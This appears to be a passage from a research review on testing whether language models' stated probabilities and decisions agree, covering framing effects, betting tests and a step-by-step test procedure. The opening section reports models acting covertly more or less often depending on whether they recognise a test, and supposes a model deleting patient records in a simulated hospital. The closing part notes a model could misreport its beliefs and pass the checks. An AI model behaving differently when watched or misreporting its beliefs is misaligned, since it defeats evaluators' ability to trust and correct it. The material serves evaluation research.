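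### Does recognising a test change the answer?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' internal representations of being tested, which changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed remarks about testing in models' written reasoning, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models, but the effect on answers was small at most.

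An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 Anthropic document.

Recognizing that a scenario is a test probably matters less for factual and probabilistic questions than for moral ones. Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup is the same whether or not anyone is testing the model, and the model's forecasts still have to agree for it to look good. In a dilemma about reporting fraud, however, it might choose the answer it expects the tester to approve of. Li and colleagues note that a model could also behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It could then sincerely say that destroying patients' records is wrong and delete some in an obviously fictional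 hospital without contradicting itself.

To see whether this is happening, a tester could write plain and more realistic versions of the same dilemma, keeping the relevant facts identical. After each answer, the tester could ask the model in a copy of the conversation whether the dilemma looked like a test, as Luo and colleagues did in Twenty Questions. Suppose the dilemma is whether to report a fraud, and the model reports it in 18 of 20 plain versions, most of which it calls tests, but in only 9 of 20 realistic ones, which it usually takes for real. That would suggest that recognizing a test changed its answer, although the realistic details might instead have made the fraud seem less certain or less serious.

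A simpler check is to remove the cases in which the model mentioned a test and see whether the result remains. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* did this after finding that models' written reasoning differed depending on whether a cue came from the user or a tool. The difference remained, and in one model, Kimi K2.6, it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. Recognising the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the check can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

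## How can a tester tell an inconsistent belief from an effect of wording?

Two clashing answers usually have more than one possible explanation. A tester learns more by asking many questions about the same case and checking whether a single degree of belief could explain all the answers. If it could, the clash probably arose when the model turned that belief into words or a choice. Otherwise, the model may have conflicting beliefs or no settled belief. The most thorough test of this kind comes from Smolin and Wilder.

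### Sixteen questions about each case

Nine models received 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, which was medical, the model read a short profile of a patient, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a Werewolf game and judged whether one player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials from a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would give the higher average answer.

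Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was: as a number, as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 formed four matched sets of three. One set looked like this:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%.
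- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.

All three prompts call for the same choice. Let z be the probability that the patient has the disease. As with the two-to-one bet discussed earlier, accepting gains points on average when z is above one third. In the third prompt, the expected loss is 2z without screening and 1 − z with it, so screening is better when 2z > 1 − z, which is again when z is above one third. If the bet gains r points instead of two, and a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used r = 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

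### One number behind the answers

The method treats z as a latent belief. Nobody observes it directly, but it has to account for all 16 answers about a case. For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model acts, for example by screening the patient, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds scale that Potash also used. The constant αⱼ describes how ready the model is to act when z is one half. The constant βⱼ, which must be positive, describes how sharply its choices respond to its belief. Both constants stay the same for every case in a domain, and only z varies from patient to patient. Without that restriction, the formula could fit any set of answers.

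The model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not, found by solving logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. Suppose the threshold is one third and βⱼ is 2. The model then acts 80% of the time when z is 0.5 and 20% of the time when z is 0.2. If βⱼ is 10 with the same threshold, the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%, so the model almost follows a fixed rule.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the numerical probabilities the model reports scatter randomly around z. So z is on the same scale as those reports, but any single report may be a poor measurement of it.

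They estimated the constants on one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable.

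A harder test fitted the constants on two of the three framings and predicted decisions under the third, with the threshold implied by the new prompt as the only new input. Another fitted them on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. In both tests, predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got considerably worse for the weaker ones. A strong model's answers to a bet could therefore be predicted from its answers to other kinds of prompt, which would be surprising if the model's opinion about the patient changed with the wording.

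Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model often held one belief for talking about a patient and an unrelated one for acting, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models.

### The same belief on different scales

A model can be predictable and still give answers that conflict. The following answers are invented.

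| Patient | Stated probability of disease | Screens at a threshold of 33.3%? | Accepts the two-to-one bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | No | No |
| B | 40% | Yes | No |
| C | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The answers about patient B conflict, because at 40% the bet has an expected gain of 0.2 points. But all three columns put the patients in the same order. One belief per patient explains the whole table if the model screens at a probability of about 33% or higher and bets at about 50% or higher. If the model had accepted the bet on patient A and declined it on patient C, no single belief could have produced both columns.

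Smolin and Wilder found this sort of shift in the less capable models. They compared the effective thresholds of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra with the thresholds the prompts implied, and Terra's were the closest match. The weaker models' thresholds varied systematically with the framing, and models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

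This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it doesn't make the answers about patient B consistent. If the goal is to score points, the model should take the bet. The diagnosis does change the remedy, because more facts about kidney disease won't help a model that already ranks the patients correctly, but stating the threshold might.

A difference between two framings is also better evidence of such a shift than a difference between a framing and the stated probability. The method takes its scale from the stated probabilities, so a model that understated all of them would appear to act at thresholds that were too low, even if it followed every instruction.

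### Two sessions, two lines of reasoning

All 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering, and this reasoning can create a conflict between conversations even when each one is consistent. In one conversation, a model may focus on a patient's age and estimate 35%. In the next, it may focus on the patient's normal blood pressure, estimate 15% and decide against screening. If a tester compares the 35% from the first conversation with the decision from the second, the model will appear to act against its belief.

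This seems to happen often, since about half of the variation in two models' estimates, as noted earlier, came from differences between passages of reasoning. The share may be different in stronger models. Where possible, a tester should collect the probability and the decision after the same passage of reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder did in a follow-up.

### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

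Their first experiment asked whether models update their beliefs correctly. The model saw some of a patient's measurements, such as age and glucose level, and judged whether the patient was diabetic. It then saw the remaining measurements and judged again. Pal and colleagues also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those remaining measurements were for a diabetic patient and for a healthy one. Bayes' rule combines these with the first probability, p₁, to give the probability the model should have reached:

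p₂* = P(E | D) × p₁ / [P(E | D) × p₁ + P(E | not D) × (1 − p₁)]

Here D means that the patient has diabetes and E is the new evidence. The average squared gap between p₂* and the model's second answer ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. In six of the seven models, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra evidence.

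These gaps may be due largely to how the researchers measured belief. Models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so Pal and colleagues told them to reply only "T" or "F" and took the probability of "T" as the model's degree of belief. A model that considers diabetes 40% likely may be almost certain to reply "F", because "F" is more likely to be correct. If new evidence raises its estimate to 60%, it may become almost certain to reply "T". The change from 40% to 60% requires evidence about 2.25 times as likely in diabetic patients as in healthy ones, but the measured change could be from 1% to 99%, which would require evidence about 9,800 times as likely. A model could therefore update sensibly and still appear to break Bayes' rule badly. This might also explain why the small Llama model did best, if it answered less decisively.

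The second experiment used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Pal and colleagues obtained the model's probability for each event, then showed it a market probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it when the market probability is 45% and against it when the market probability is 70%. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and some, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side most of the time.

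When the researchers asked about a fair coin at a market probability of 25% or 75%, six of the seven models always chose the right side, so inability to bet doesn't explain this result. Deferring to the market doesn't explain it either. A model that starts at 60% and moves towards a market probability of 45% will still be above 45% unless it overshoots, so it should still bet on the event.

Each model also chose very similar sides whether it was prompted to maximise its expected money or to bet more cautiously, with a correlation of around 85% to 90%. Pal and colleagues take this to mean that the actions are consistent with each other but not with the beliefs. It could also mean that both betting prompts biased the model in the same direction. The betting prompt printed in the paper contains one worked example, in which someone whose estimate is ten points above the market bets on "Yes".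 A model that imitated the example would bet on "Yes" whatever it believed. Testing the model with a coin wouldn't reveal this, because the coin prompt had examples of both bets.

A third experiment shows that a model can look very inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on how the tester measures its confidence. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models defended them. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, which would give a rank correlation of 1 between confidence and defending the answer. On a set of short factual questions, the correlation for Llama was −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from a single "T" or "F", and 0.64 when they asked the question 100 times and counted how often the same answer came back. Pal and colleagues accept that poor ways of extracting confidence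 may have caused some of the inconsistencies they report.

### Checking a stated belief without knowing the goal

A tester who uses bets has to assume that the model wants to win. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid assuming any particular goal. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then tested whether any roughly rational decision-maker could have held the stated probabilities and made those choices.

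Such a decision-maker has to meet two conditions. First, the stated probability must reflect all the relevant information the model has about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have the disease but only 10 of the 60 do, the model's diagnoses reflected information that its stated probabilities left out.

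Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The model may be cautious or reckless, and may sometimes choose at random, but it can't become less inclined to diagnose a disease as it becomes more confident that the patient has it.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's true medical condition from the model's stated probability, then added the model's decision to see how much the prediction improved. The average squared error fell by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The second condition clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama's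 judgements about feverish children.

The researchers describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not on every task. For heart disease, adding DeepSeek's decisions reduced the error by 22%.

Chance variation in the stated probabilities could produce some of these failures. Patients to whom a model gives a 30% probability on one occasion will include some it would usually put at 20% and others at 40%. In a separate conversation, it will diagnose more of the second group, who are also more often ill, so its decisions add information about who is ill even if the model has only one underlying belief about each patient. Smolin and Wilder applied the same condition to the belief they had inferred from all 16 answers instead of one report, and found that decisions added little further information in the most capable models. But they had used the decision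 under test to infer that belief, which makes the condition somewhat easier to meet.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues also used the law of total probability to check whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. A model's decisions can follow from its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict each other.

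### Why the conclusions differ

Smolin and Wilder's use of newer models explains part of the difference. Their favourable results come mainly from the strongest of their nine models, which include GPT-5.6 Terra, whereas three of Pal and colleagues' seven are small open models from 2024. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model in 2025, so age can't fully explain the difference.

Smolin and Wilder also asked for reasoning before every answer, while Pal and colleagues' "T" or "F" prompts ruled it out. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning first can make a large difference, using six recent small models. In one case, a student is struggling, unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. A model should therefore offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above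 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. When they reasoned step by step first, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. However, reasoning does not guarantee consistency. In the study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, adding a decision to GPT-5's stated probability helped almost as much with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning.

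Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also separate changing an estimate when only the costs are new from acting against an estimate. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone, and later for a probability and a decision together, with the costs shown. The untrained models' probabilities often moved by 10 to 27 percentage points once the costs appeared, after an allowance for chance. A model might say 5% at first, say 20% after reading what a dropout costs, and then offer support, a decision that fits 20% but not 5%. Pal and colleagues compared bets with probabilities from an earlier conversation, so they could not tell whether a model had changed its estimate or acted against it.

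Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained models on some descriptions of the costs. The models then made fewer decisions that contradicted their beliefs, but they improved least when the costs were described in an unfamiliar way. Their estimates, by contrast, were less stable when the subject was unfamiliar. This suggests that many of the contradictory decisions came from trouble working out what a particular wording called for, not from conflicting views about the case.

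Wording also affects strong models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, and replaced statements such as "60% chance of success" with "40% chance of not succeeding". The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendations changed in 32% of comparisons overall, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

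These figures don't refute Smolin and Wilder, who stated a threshold or payoffs in all their matched prompts. Most of the scenarios in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* don't specify how much the person would gain from success or suffer from failure, so the probability alone doesn't determine what to recommend. Wording may have more influence when the model has to supply these values itself.

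All these decisions were also one-off choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that current models, even with extended reasoning, did not reliably use their beliefs to choose actions that provide useful information. A model whose beliefs predict its answers about a patient may still be poor at deciding which test to order next.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines checks from these studies. Before starting, the tester should write down the results they would expect under each explanation, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit the one they favour.

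1. Repeat the identical prompts, in fresh conversations and with fresh reasoning. This gives the noise floor. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculate the average gap to expect between a new probability and the mean of five earlier ones when nothing has changed. It is √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5), where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the new answers and σ₂ that of the earlier ones. If both are 10 percentage points, the expected gap is almost 9 points, so a 5-point gap would mean nothing.

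2. Vary wording that should not matter. Use several rewordings, including a different order of options and matched framings like those for the kidney patients. In a follow-up with three models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that identical prompts led to different recommendations in 7% of comparisons, while switching between success and failure did so in 34%. Chance could not have produced most of those changes.

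3. Vary the assumption that should matter. A model that gives the same answer to everything will pass the second step perfectly, so the tester also needs a change to which it ought to respond. If a model puts a patient's risk at 10%, it should decline to screen when a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm and agree when it costs 19 times as much. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

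4. Allow a neutral answer. In the study of success and failure wording, 98% of the changed recommendations moved into or out of "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of all comparisons switched between "yes" and "no". With only "yes" and "no" available, a tester could not have seen that most of the changes were between commitment and doubt. The tester should also include cases where the neutral answer is correct. When Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed a cost that the decision required, untrained models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of items. A model that never uses the neutral option may simply not notice when it applies.

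5. Present the conflicting answers together and ask whether they can all be right. The tester can also put both wordings into the original question. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues stated the chance of success and the chance of failure side by side, changes of recommendation fell from 34% to 7%, about the rate for identical prompts. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced them only to 23%. If a conflict disappears when equivalent wordings appear together, the separate wordings probably caused it.

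6. Check the interpretation. Define any word that could have two meanings and ask again. This serves the same purpose as the questions about male ducks, but it relies on new answers instead of the model's account of what it meant.

### An example with two diagnoses

All the numbers in this example are invented. A prompt describes a bridge repair that is due to finish on 10 June. The tester asks two questions in separate conversations:

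- How likely is it that the repair will be finished by 30 June?
- How likely is it that the repair will run past 30 June?

Models A and B each give average answers of 70% and 55%, which add up to 125%, 25 points too high.

The model may hold conflicting assumptions, relying on the published schedule when asked about finishing and on the poor record of public works when asked about delay. Or it may read the questions differently from the tester, taking "finished" to mean open to traffic and "run past" to mean that some work remains. Then both answers could be right, because a bridge can reopen while workers are still painting the railings.

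The table shows how far the two answers exceed 100% in total, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs of each question.

| Change to the prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Four rewordings of the questions | 27, 2, −3, 1 | 22, 26, 24, 27 |
| The contractor finished its last 20 jobs on time | 24 | 2 |
| The contractor's lorries are blue | 26 | 24 |
| "Finished" means that all work is complete | 1 | 23 |

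Chance can't explain the original conflict in either model. If single answers have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 1.8, and the sum of two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5. An excess of 25 points is ten times that. The excesses of −3 to 2 points are all small enough to be due to chance.

Model A's conflict depends on the wording. Three of the four rewordings remove it, and so does defining "finished". The contractor's good record raises A's first answer and lowers its second by about the same amount, as it should, but does not change the excess. When the tester shows A both answers, 18 of 20 runs produce the explanation that both can be right because the bridge may open before the work ends. That explanation would be weak evidence alone, but the effect of defining "finished" confirms it.

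Model B's answers still conflict after every rewording and after the tester supplies the definition. The conflict disappears only when the tester adds the contractor's record. That record is a reason to rely on the schedule and discount the usual delays, so both assumptions now lead to the same forecast. Mentioning the blue lorries has no effect. When shown its two answers, B responds in 19 of 20 runs that they can't both be right, but it lowers the 70% in nine of those runs and the 55% in the other ten. B seems to have two competing estimates and no settled way to choose between them.

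When the tester allows the answer "not enough information", neither model selects it in more than two of 20 runs, so forced guesses are an unlikely cause. The excess in B's total fell to 2 points after B received the information about the contractor. This counts against a habit of stating every probability too high, which would push the total above 100% under any wording and should have persisted after the new information.

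### What the procedure cannot settle

Rewording will often remove only part of the excess. If it reduced an excess of 25 points to 12, both explanations might be partly right. The tester couldn't simply attribute 13 points to wording and 12 to belief, because a particular wording may prompt the model to use one of the conflicting assumptions.

The procedure also depends on the tester's judgement of what is irrelevant. This is easy to judge for the colour of a lorry, and fairly easy when arithmetic shows that two bets are equivalent. In a moral dilemma, people often disagree about what is irrelevant, as with the change of narrator in the Reddit posts, and the second step then has no agreed control.

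A finite number of rewordings also cannot rule out an effect of wording. Model B's conflict persisted through four, but a fifth might remove it. Passing the tests is not conclusive either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that a model that meets both of their conditions has only avoided detection, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Finally, Model B may never hold both assumptions at once. It might rely on the schedule throughout one conversation and on the record of public works throughout another. Whether that makes B inconsistent depends on whether beliefs belong to the model as a whole or to each conversation, as discussed earlier. Asking both questions in one conversation wouldn't settle this, because the first answer could change the second.
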